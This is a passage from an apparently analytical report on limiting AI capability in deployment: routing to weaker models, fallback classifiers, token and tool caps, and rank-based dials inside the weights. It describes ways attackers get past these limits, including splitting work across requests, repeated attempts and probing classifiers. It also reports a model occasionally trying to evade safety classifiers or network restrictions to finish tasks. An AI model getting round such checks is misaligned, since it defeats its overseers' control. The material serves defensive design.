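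- *φ* is the allocation rule, which turns that information into a level, so *g*(*x*) = *φ*(*s*(*x*)).
- *y* is the output the model produces at that level.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is a score from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, a draft scores 1 if it needs no correction and 0 otherwise.
- *u*₀ is the performance target, here 0.95.
- E is the average over the workload and, for the score, over the random variation in the model's outputs.

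A fixed level is the simplest allocation rule. Stepwise escalation starts low and moves up one level at a time when the model seems uncertain. A third rule starts at the lowest level but jumps straight to full capability if the first attempt looks doubtful, so it never needs more than two runs.

Suppose the insurer has four levels and its whole workload is 1,000 claims. Level 1 is enough for 700 of them, 250 need level 2, and 50 need level 4. Running every claim at level 2 gets 950 right, which exactly meets the target. If the 1,000 claims were only a sample of the workload, 50 errors would be too many to pass. With perfect sorting, the insurer could run the 700 easy claims at level 1 and the rest at level 2. It would still get 950 right, at an average level of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3.

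| Rule | Average level | Highest level | Correct drafts | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at level 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Perfect sorting, nothing above level 2 | 1.3 | 2 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Stepwise, up to level 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Jump from level 1 to level 4 | 1.9 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

The hardest 50 claims fail even at level 2, so running them at level 1 would lower the average from 1.3 to 1.25 without losing any correct drafts. The objective therefore rewards giving up on the hardest claims, which is another reason to give them a separate target.

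The last two rows assume that the rule detects every bad draft, but a model can be confidently wrong, and then nothing triggers escalation. Jumping can also use more capability than a fixed level, as it did in some of Rauba and colleagues' experiments on small Pythia and Qwen models.

Research suggests that real routers are far from perfect at sorting requests. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. Requests that few models could answer made up 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark but caused more than half of the shortfall on every one. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covered 33 models, also found a large gap. Its best single model averaged 68.0, its best router 71.9 and the oracle 91.6,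 according to figures quoted in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026).

The insurer's problem may be easier than a router's. Routers choose among separately trained models with different strengths, while the insurer's levels run from weaker to stronger, so moving a request up a level usually doesn't reduce accuracy. Many requests also need little capability. In *LLMRank* (2025), models with under 20 billion parameters were the best choice for 52.8% of prompts, though the models compared are now old. The insurer should still treat 1.3 as a bound on what sorting could achieve and measure how its actual rule performs on real claims.

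### The average and the maximum

A low average level does not limit misuse, because an attacker needs only one request that runs at a high level. A set of 1,000 requests can average 1.3 even if 100 of them run at level 4. Under stepwise escalation, adding one malicious request at level 4 to the insurer's 1,000 claims raises the average from 1.400 to 1.403, too small a change to notice.

The attacker can also keep trying. If each disguised request has a 5% chance of reaching level 4, the attacker has a 95% chance of reaching it at least once in 59 attempts, by the same calculation used for the sample size. Rauba and colleagues let the allocation rule use information such as the user's location or past behaviour, but their experiments use only the prompt, which the attacker writes.

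A security limit therefore has to cap the maximum, by adding the condition that *g*(*x*) ≤ *c* for every request *x* it covers, where *c* is the ceiling. This is an inference from the objective, not a result from Rauba and colleagues, who mention ceilings for individual requests but minimise the average.

With a ceiling of 2, the claims desk still meets its target, and the 50 hardest claims go to a person or to a separate service that runs at level 4. Only a few senior handlers should be able to open that service, and no text in a claimant's letter should be able to trigger it. The service needs its own limit and safeguards.

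The average level still matters for harm that nobody is trying to cause. If a model occasionally misbehaves during ordinary work, the damage it can do depends on how many requests run at a high level. Starting at level 1 under a ceiling of 2 keeps 700 of the 1,000 claims at the lower level, which reduces the potential damage and probably the cost, but it shouldn't count as protection against an attacker.

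### One dial for several abilities

Numbering the levels from 1 to 4 treats capability as one quantity, as Bostrom's dilemma did. If the abilities needed for claims work and exploit writing rise and fall together, one level can limit both. Otherwise, we can infer little about a model's ability to write exploits from a level chosen for claims work.

Models' scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 configurations of frontier models on twelve benchmarks and found that every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 across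 categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, one general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared across benchmarks, and 59.6% after adjusting for release date. The size of that drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark of professional work slightly better than one overall index did, explaining about 81% of the variation compared with 77%. The advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

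Other results show more separation between abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds several distinct skills among 60 models on 44 benchmarks, and models that look similar overall have different skill profiles. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a code-writing benchmark and a test of hard general knowledge, although some of its comparisons use as few as five models.

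Even with a correlation of 0.79, a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for about 62% (0.79 squared) of the variation in ranks on another, so a model can still rank quite differently on the two. These studies also compare different models, whereas throttling changes one model. Cutting that model's reasoning might ruin its arithmetic but not affect its recall of facts. Rauba and colleagues warn that there is no reason to expect a given setting of their control to correspond to any particular ability.

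Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why benchmark scores correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them together because customers want them all. The article finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation in Claude models, which tend to be strong at carrying out computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics than their general level would suggest.

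In a deep world, a single dial would be predictable but inflexible. Turning it down to level 2 for claims work would also reduce exploit writing, but the insurer would have to accept whatever ability to write exploits remained at that level. In a contingent world, the provider could reduce exploit writing on its own, but the claims score would not show whether this had worked.

Either way, the insurer needs to test directly for dangerous abilities at its chosen level. It can set a minimum for the abilities that claims require, such as reading long documents, and a maximum for those it wants to withhold. If the assistant can still write working exploits at level 2, the insurer can't just switch to level 1, because only 70% of drafts would be right. The provider would then have to withhold exploit writing separately.

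### When to measure again

The measured level holds only for the system and workload the insurer tested. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a stopping rule on one task and used it on another, its error rate exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Recalibrating on the new task brought the error rate back under the target in every pair. A claims desk's workload usually changes less than a switch between benchmarks, but adding a new kind of policy, such as pet insurance, could be a comparable change.

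The insurer should repeat the measurement whenever the provider changes the model, even if the reasoning effort stays the same. It should also repeat the measurement if the instructions, tools, mix of claims or target change. Dangerous abilities need retesting even if nothing in the system has changed, because testers may have found better ways to elicit them.

Some changes happen gradually, so Dong and colleagues also recommend periodic audits that run both the limited and the full model on a labelled sample of current traffic. The claims handlers already produce labels by signing or correcting 500 drafts a day. A rise in corrections gives early warning with little extra work, but it can't replace the audit, because handlers miss some errors and their corrections don't show whether the full model would have done better.

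## Routing to weaker models and capping resources

Once the insurer has found the level of capability its claims need, the provider can already hold the assistant to that level without changing a model's weights. It can send requests to a weaker model, cap the resources a request may use, or withdraw tools. All of these limits suppress capability without removing it.

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed similar options for developers who discover a danger in a model they have already released. These included restricting individual users, limiting how often people can call the model, restricting its features and shutting it down. Their plan was meant for emergencies, whereas throttling applies the milder restrictions from the first day of deployment.

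In the table below, context means the text a model can process at once, and a run is everything an agent does on one task before it stops.

| Limit | What it restricts | Who can change it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model for every request | All abilities, though not equally | Whoever sets the model's name in the software, unless the provider ties the account to one model | The smaller model can still do some harm, and its successor can do more |
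| Fallback on flagged requests | Abilities that a classifier recognises | The provider | The classifier misses a disguised request |
| Cap on reasoning tokens | Work on a single answer | Whoever writes the request, up to the provider's maximum | The user splits the problem into parts |
| Cap on context | Material the model can consider together | The insurer's software or the provider | The user carries notes from one request to the next |
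| Cap on run length | Steps an agent takes without stopping | The insurer's software or the provider | The user starts a new run where the last one ended |
| Cap on attempts | Tries per account | The insurer or the provider | The user borrows or opens another account |
| Withdrawal of tools | What the system can reach | The insurer, or the provider for tools it hosts | A remaining tool does more than anyone intended |

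### One request through Fable 5's fallback

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented example of fallback. When it launched in June 2026, Fable 5 answered most requests, and Anthropic sent flagged ones to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model. Separate AI systems called classifiers flag potential misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Another classifier covers requests about developing frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first limited these requests without telling users.

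Suppose the claims handler who wants the garage's original invoice asks Fable 5, in Anthropic's own app, to help break into the billing server. Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the model, describes what happens next:

1. A small detector called a probe reads Fable 5's activations. The probe screens all traffic.
2. The probe finds the request suspicious and passes the conversation to a language model trained as a classifier. Its verdict and the probe's together decide whether to block.
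3. The system blocks Fable 5 from answering.
4. Opus 4.8 receives the request and answers it. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may well refuse too.
5. The app tells the handler which model answered.

The insurer's assistant uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API), which by default refuses a flagged request and returns the reason, such as "cyber". According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the insurer's software can ask in each request for fallback, so that another model answers if the first refuses. The software can either specify up to three fallback models from a permitted list or let Anthropic choose. The response identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another, so the insurer can log every switch.

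Streaming, which shows users an answer as the model writes it, weakens this limit slightly. If the classifier flags a streamed answer halfway through, the user keeps what Fable 5 has already written and Opus 4.8 continues from there. Without streaming, the response doesn't include Fable 5's part. Claims handlers don't need to watch a draft appear, so the insurer can turn streaming off.

After a switch, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but it doesn't reliably keep the user off Fable 5, because Anthropic promises only best effort and the user can start a new conversation with Fable 5.

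An attacker can also learn from a visible switch which wording the classifier caught. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them. Honest users gain more from the notice, since they know a weaker model answered and can check its work accordingly.

### What the fallback model can still do

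Fallback limits a flagged request to what the weaker model can do. Anthropic's system card gives mixed evidence for the claim in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. One test, run with safeguards off, asked models to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. Another test asked them to reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source software from a description, and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore removes most of an attacker's ability to write exploits but little of the ability to reproduce known flaws.

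Even an 8.8% success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.8% chance, 25 attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 90% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some crashes are easier to exploit than others, and Opus 4.8's safeguards would also hinder an attacker. But attackers can find out whether an exploit works by running it, so a failed attempt sets them back little. A cap on attempts is most useful for tasks like this.

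The fallback model may also change. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that flagged biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5 in August 2026. At launch, Anthropic's apps used the most recent Opus model by default, so the capability available to flagged requests can rise whenever a better Opus comes out. The insurer should name the fallback model in its limit and test again before accepting a replacement.

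### Missed requests

In a standard test of exploit writing, Anthropic's cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, on average after 27 turns. A turn is one step in which the model writes something or uses a tool, so Fable 5 could have done a fair amount of work before the switch to a weaker model. A cap on run length limits that work. If a claim draft takes five turns, a cap of ten would end a typical exploit run before the classifiers flagged it, although the user could start another.

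The classifiers are harder to judge against people who try to fool them. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got Fable 5 to answer single harmful cyber questions within a few hours. About two days later, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. Anthropic also ran a public contest on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks. Contestants couldn't use the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so a real attacker would have more options.

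Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and could split a task into harmless-looking pieces. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. That is a large improvement, though it was measured on the developer's own test. In the system card, Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can get past them.

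A reported bypass led to the US government's order against Fable 5 in June. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only that one known technique and doesn't measure how many unknown ones would work.

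Anthropic also found that weaker models could provide everything the bypass had given users. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration involved. This makes the bypass less alarming, but it also means an insurer can't assume that a small model is unable to write exploits.

### False alarms

Classifiers raise many false alarms partly because developers design them to. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, so that they also block harmful requests that are slightly disguised. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

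At launch Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for a particular customer depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8, according to the system card. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so fallback removed about two thirds of the lead it would have had over Opus 4.8. Some of the tasks may involve security work, so some of the switches may have been justified.

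Developers can reduce false alarms after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back. In September, Anthropic gave the successor model, Fable 5.1, a wider cyber safety margin but allowed all of the model's users to search source code for vulnerabilities. Because the rules change this often, the insurer can't rely on a trigger rate it measured at launch.

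Claims work could also trigger these classifiers, for example when a claim includes a toxicology report or describes a cyberattack on a shop. The insurer drafts 125,000 claims a year. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or 1,250, and catches 9 of the year's 10 real attempts at misuse. Then 9 of its 1,259 flags, or 0.7%, are correct. If the system refused the wrongly flagged claims, handlers would have to write 1,250 drafts themselves. If it instead fell back to a model that gets 95% of drafts right rather than 98%, about 38 more drafts would be faulty. The main advantage of fallback over refusal is that wrong flags do less harm, so a provider can flag more requests as a precaution.

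### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement four months before Anthropic. In February 2026, it launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. Fortune (2026) reported that this was a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older, less cyber-capable model.

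OpenAI first applied its checks to whole accounts, and an affected user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The company planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. Account-level checks are harder on programmers the monitor flags by mistake, because they may lose the better model for unrelated work too. But these checks work better against someone who splits an attack across many innocent-looking requests.

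At first, only an early test version of OpenAI's command-line program displayed a message about rerouting. Other programs were due to add one within days. Developers could have detected the rerouting by checking their API logs, which listed the model that answered.

### Access tiers

Access tiers give some users more capability than others, often from the same weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5 and offered it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also planned a tier for biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

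When no classifier triggers, the two versions perform almost identically. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. Fallback to a weaker model reduces performance very little on that kind of work, which makes it attractive to a provider with many kinds of customer.

Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI asks individuals to verify their identity and lets companies apply for whole teams. It has since added tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval for Blue covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, and Red needs separate approval. OpenAI's listed conditions for individuals include hardware security keys. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities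 to a small group of testers.

Tiered access depends on reliably checking who belongs in each tier. An attacker who steals a vetted analyst's account gets the analyst's access, and a vetted analyst can turn dishonest. The June order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

The insurer belongs in the ordinary public tier, and the security firm that tests its clients' defences should apply for a higher one. In the public tier, OpenAI can suspend a single end user for suspicious activity if the customer provides a separate identifier for each user. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so one dishonest claims handler could halt the insurer's work on 500 claims a day.

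### How capability changes with computation

Token caps remove some dangerous ability, especially on the hardest tasks. AISI gave AI agents increasing token budgets for each task and found that they solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens, and sometimes as many as 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The Decoder reports that the gain on mathematical and academic questions was about 22%.

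These budgets are far larger than claims work needs. A typical draft is 1,000 tokens long, so 10 million tokens would be enough for 10,000 drafts. A cap could be well above what a claim needs and still well below what the hardest attacks need, which makes throttling easy.

A computation cap that stops today's model may not stop the next one, because newer models need less computation for the same task. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest cyber tasks in one of AISI's test suites even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular also found that newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens, so a generous cap becomes riskier with each release.

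Capping a model's tokens barely weakens some abilities. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored 98.3% on problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at low reasoning effort, using about 42,000 tokens per attempt. It scored 99.8% at higher settings, the second-highest of which used about 100,000 tokens. Recall needs even fewer tokens, since a dangerous fact can fit in one sentence. A token cap is therefore more useful against long projects, such as breaking into a network, than against single dangerous answers.

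### Work spread over many requests

A cap on each request doesn't limit the total number of tokens a person can use. The break-in described earlier takes 720,000 tokens. Suppose the insurer caps each request at 4,000 tokens, which is ample for a claim. The handler can divide the break-in into 180 requests, ask for a summary at the end of each one and paste it into the next. The claims desk sends 500 requests on a normal day, so 180 more over a week might not stand out.

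A daily cap on each account works better. If ten handlers each draft 50 claims a day, a cap of 200,000 tokens per handler covers the work, and the break-in would take almost four days on one account. But someone with all ten passwords has 2 million tokens a day, and the break-in needs only about a third of that. The insurer can't lower the total much without delaying honest work, and an attacker can also use accounts that belong to other customers or are with other providers.

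Splitting the work can make it harder to complete, because summaries lose details and some steps may need more reasoning than one request allows. AISI's results come from long continuous runs, so they don't measure how much capability remains when somebody splits the work. Anthropic's automated attacker did get short, simple tasks past a filter by splitting them.

Providers try to catch this kind of attack by looking at many requests together. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. This method may find an attack only after it has succeeded, and it works poorly if the requests come from accounts that nobody has linked to each other.

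The insurer can set a simpler limit because its work is divided into claims. Its software can write each request from an open claim file, instead of giving handlers a free text box, and allow five requests per claim. A handler who wants 180 requests for a break-in would then have to misuse at least 36 claims, and somebody may check their files.

### Taking away tools

OpenAI lets GPT-5.3-Codex users choose, for each project, which websites the agent may visit, if any. The claims assistant only needs to read the current claim file and save a draft, so it needs no web access.

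The insurer has to enforce this by blocking the connection on its network, not just by an instruction in the system prompt, because a model told not to use a tool may use it anyway. While monitoring its own use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, apparently to finish the user's task. These and rarer attempts to access services illegitimately together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At 0.01%, 125,000 drafts a year would include about a dozen such attempts. The claims assistant has less reason to try, so its rate is probably lower, but the insurer should still block the connection.

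For agents that must keep powerful tools, such as the security firm's, OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed action against an approved list before the agent carries it out, and to deny the action if the check is unavailable.

A tool that sounds harmless may also do more than it appears to. For example, if the claims assistant's file reader can open web addresses, a link in a claimant's letter can give the assistant web access again. Somebody therefore has to test which inputs each remaining tool accepts.

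### A standing limit for the claims desk

A classifier limits only the requests it flags as suspicious, so any request it misses gets the full model. A standing limit applies to every request, whether or not anyone has recognised an attack. Providers with many kinds of customer have good reason to prefer classifiers, because a standing limit on exploit writing that was strict enough to be safe would also take useful help away from programmers. The insurer's work is narrow enough that it should choose a standing limit.

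The simplest one is the ceiling at level 2, which still meets the performance target. But by the earlier estimate, using a weaker model for every claim adds about £7,800 a year in correction costs, which is more than it saves once the assistant has no internet connection. A lower rental price might make up the difference. Otherwise the insurer can keep the stronger model and block program code in every answer. A cover story doesn't get around this rule, because it depends only on what the answer contains. The handler could still ask for the exploit in plain English and have another model turn it into code, so the insurer should test for that too.

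A classifier with visible fallback fits better in the separate service for the 50 hardest claims, where a low ceiling would defeat the service's purpose. The provider should keep the settings for both services on its own systems and change them only when a named person at the insurer asks. If the limit were set in the insurer's software, anyone who can edit that software could remove it.

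## Limiting capability inside the model

Routing, token caps and filters leave the model itself unchanged. A provider can also limit the model's internal computation as it answers a request. Some internal limits only suppress a skill, so the provider can switch it off for certain requests or customers and leave it on for others. Other methods are meant to remove the skill from the weights.

### Splitting a matrix into components

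Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. In each layer, the model multiplies a list of activations by a matrix to get a new list. Rauba and colleagues turn these matrices into dials, in a design they call Nested Least-Privilege Networks. They replace a weight matrix *W* with two matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is approximately *W*. Each column of *B* multiplied by the matching row of *A* gives one component, and all the components together add up to *BA*. A setting *g* keeps only the first *g* components:

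*W*(*g*) = Σ *B*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, for *i* from 1 to *g*

The setting *g* caps the matrix's rank, the number of independent components in it. To see what a lower rank does in a two-by-two example, let *B* have the rows (2, 1) and (2, −1), and let *A* have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first component is the column (2, 2) times the row (1, 1), which gives the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). The second is the column (1, −1) times the row (1, −1), which gives the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

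| Setting *g* | Rows of *W*(*g*) | Output for input (1, 0) | Output for input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 2), (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (2, −2) |

At *g* = 1, the layer responds only to the sum of its two inputs and always outputs two equal numbers, so it can't produce (3, 1). Every output possible at one setting is also possible at the next one up. The matrix stays the same size at every setting, so the rest of the model doesn't need to change.

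An attacker who keeps trying may eventually get past a filter, because the model behind it still computes the harmful answer. Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated queries can't recover what the dial has suppressed unless something raises *g*. This holds for the single layer above. In a whole model, other layers may supply what one layer has lost, and Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the rank in one place may not remove a capability entirely.

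### Monitor, allocator and enforcer

Rauba and colleagues split control of the dial among three parts. A monitor collects signals about a request, such as its text or the user's role. An allocator turns those signals into a value of *g*, using one of the allocation rules described earlier. An enforcer then substitutes *W*(*g*) in every modified layer and runs the model.

In their escalation experiments, the signal is the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.97, its uncertainty is 0.03. The allocator raises *g* when the uncertainty exceeds a preset threshold.

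Only the enforcer restricts the computation, so the provider could build the claims desk's ceiling on *g* into the enforcer. No signal could then raise *g* above that ceiling.

### Training the low settings

A provider could split a finished model's matrices with singular value decomposition, a standard method that puts the largest components first, and simply drop the later ones. Rauba and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text collapsed well before the rank was low. The original training had only ever used all the components together. They therefore train the split model further:

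1. Replace the chosen matrices with *B* and *A*.
2. Run a batch of text at full rank and measure the prediction error.
3. Pick one lower rank at random, run the same batch and measure the error again.
4. Adjust *B* and *A* to reduce both errors.

The two errors count towards a combined loss, where *L* is the prediction error at a given rank and *s* is a number the training learns for that rank:

[exp(−*s*_full) × *L*_full + *s*_full] + [exp(−*s*_g) × *L*_g + *s*_g]

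A large *s* gives less weight to a rank whose error is hard to reduce. But *s* is also added to the loss, which discourages training from shrinking that weight to nothing.

After this training on general text (about a billion tokens in the subject experiments below), the model's predictions stayed close to full-rank quality and worsened gradually only at the lowest ranks. The provider can then change *g* without retraining. The training also changes the model at its full setting, so the provider should check that it still performs as well as the original.

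The method trains the model to perform as well as possible at low ranks. This helps a claims assistant meet its target there, but it also makes lowering the rank less likely to remove a dangerous skill.

### Three kinds of puzzle

Rauba and colleagues tested the dial on true-or-false puzzles of increasing difficulty. The model had to judge whether a string of brackets balanced, which of two strings was longer, or whether a string contained "aba". The table compares accuracy at full rank and at the lowest rank tested, about 6% of full rank.

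| Model | Balanced brackets | Length comparison | Contains substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% → 92% | 99% → 71% | 100% → 78% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% → 87% | 99% → 96% | 100% → 76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% → 98% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 97% |

The same cut lowered Qwen's score by 28 points on one puzzle and Llama's by only 2 on another. A setting of 6% therefore doesn't mean 6% of the capability, and Rauba and colleagues themselves call rank a proxy. Llama lost almost nothing on any puzzle, so a provider that reported only the rank could make a nearly unlimited model look tightly limited.

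They also compared allocation rules at accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. These are the results for balanced brackets on Pythia-1B, averaged over the three targets:

| Rule | Accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Always full rank | 99% | 2,048 |
| Always lowest rank | 87% | 128 |
| One fixed rank, chosen on validation data | 91% | 469 |
| Stepwise escalation | 90% | 240 |
| Jump from lowest to full | 90% | 315 |

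Stepwise escalation used about half the rank of the fixed rule and lost one point of accuracy. The rules hardly differed at the 80% target, since the lowest rank already reached 87%, but they diverged at 90% and 95%. An average over three targets can hide a miss at the strictest one, so an insurer that needs 95% would have to see that result separately.

### Suppressing one subject

A single dial weakens everything the model does, though not equally. To suppress one subject, Rauba and colleagues gave individual matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B their own dials. They tested the model on biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Turning down a single matrix had a negligible effect in most cases, but for a few matrices it clearly lowered scores in particular subjects.

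They then searched for combinations, starting with a shortlist of 20 places in the model where lowering the rank reduced accuracy by at least one point on average for the subjects to suppress and by at most one point for the subjects to keep. They added these places one at a time, up to nine, and kept the eight best combinations at each step. The score for a combination was the average accuracy on the subjects to keep, minus twice the average accuracy on the subjects to suppress, minus a penalty of 100 times any loss beyond one percentage point in a subject to keep.

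Suppose the model averages 45% on the subjects to keep and gets 40% on chemistry. The score is 0.45 − 2 × 0.40 = −0.35. A combination that lowers chemistry to 30% and leaves the other subjects unchanged scores −0.15, which is better. If the same combination also lowers biology by three points, the penalty is 100 × 0.02 = 2, and the search discards it.

This search produced the suppression of chemistry and biology described earlier, the best evidence so far that the dial can be selective. But multiple-choice questions measure recall more than the ability to guide somebody through a synthesis, and a search over many combinations may find one that scores well only because of quirks in the questions. A provider should repeat the result on new questions and test whether the dial can separate skills more closely related than chemistry and physics, such as finding a software flaw and exploiting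 it.

### The probe test

A model may fail a question because it can't work out the answer or because something stops it from giving the answer. Rauba and colleagues tried to separate these cases on Pythia-1B. They told the model to refuse bracket puzzles and write a poem about the moon instead. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct answer from the model's last-layer activations.

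At ranks of 512 and above, the model's accuracy under this instruction was near chance, but the probe recovered the correct answer almost as often as the model gave it under a normal prompt. The instruction had therefore stopped the model from giving the answer but not from computing it. At ranks of 64 and below, the model did badly even under a normal prompt, and the probe's accuracy also fell to near chance.

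Rauba and colleagues conclude that a low rank removes the capacity itself. Their linear probe test is reasonable evidence of this for a given request at a given setting, and a system prompt clearly fails the same test. However, a linear probe on one layer can miss information that a more complex classifier, or a probe on an earlier layer, would find. They also ran the test on a control that weakened the whole model, so it doesn't show what remains after suppressing only chemistry. The components are also still in the weights, and one change of setting restores them.

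The paper's claim that repeated queries can't recover a suppressed skill is also hard to reconcile with its own warning, mentioned earlier, about clever prompting and further training. It seems better to plan around the warning. The paper adds that providers could misuse the mechanism for opaque censorship or discriminatory access tiers, and recommends pairing it with transparency and attempts to break it.

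The models are also tiny by current standards. The largest has roughly a billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, has 2.4 trillion, about 2,000 times as many. Larger models may spread their skills differently, and writing a claims draft is much harder than solving a bracket puzzle.

### Steering vectors and adapters

Two other reversible methods are simpler. The first is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that the provider adds to the activations at a chosen layer. A common way to make one is to run the model on two sets of prompts, such as requests for exploits and requests for ordinary code, and subtract the average activations for the second set from those for the first. The difference is a direction associated with exploits, and the provider can shift the activations in the opposite direction.

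Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and a request produces the activations (3, 1). Subtracting twice the direction gives (1, 1). The provider could instead remove the whole component along the direction, which gives (0, 1). In a real model the list has thousands of entries, and "exploit" may not correspond to a single direction, so changing the activations along one direction can disrupt harmless programming or leave part of the skill intact.

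Rauba and colleagues object that steering leaves the capability in the model, where some prompts may still activate it. They also note that a steering vector usually makes a fixed change, whereas the rank dial has ordered settings from less to more capability. Researchers have used steering vectors to bring out capabilities as well as to change them, so anyone who controls the vector can reverse its effect.

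An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the provider trains while the original weights stay fixed. A typical one adds a low-rank product, so a layer uses *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. The provider could train one adapter for the insurer and another for a hospital, and load the one each request needs.

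The formula looks like the one for the rank dial, but the adapter keeps all of *W* and adds a correction, whereas the dial removes components from *W*. An adapter trained on examples of refusal has the usual weakness of refusal training, and anyone who runs the model without the adapter has its full capability.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden skills by never teaching them to the model. To do this, the developer filters unwanted material out of the training data, then trains the model in the usual way.

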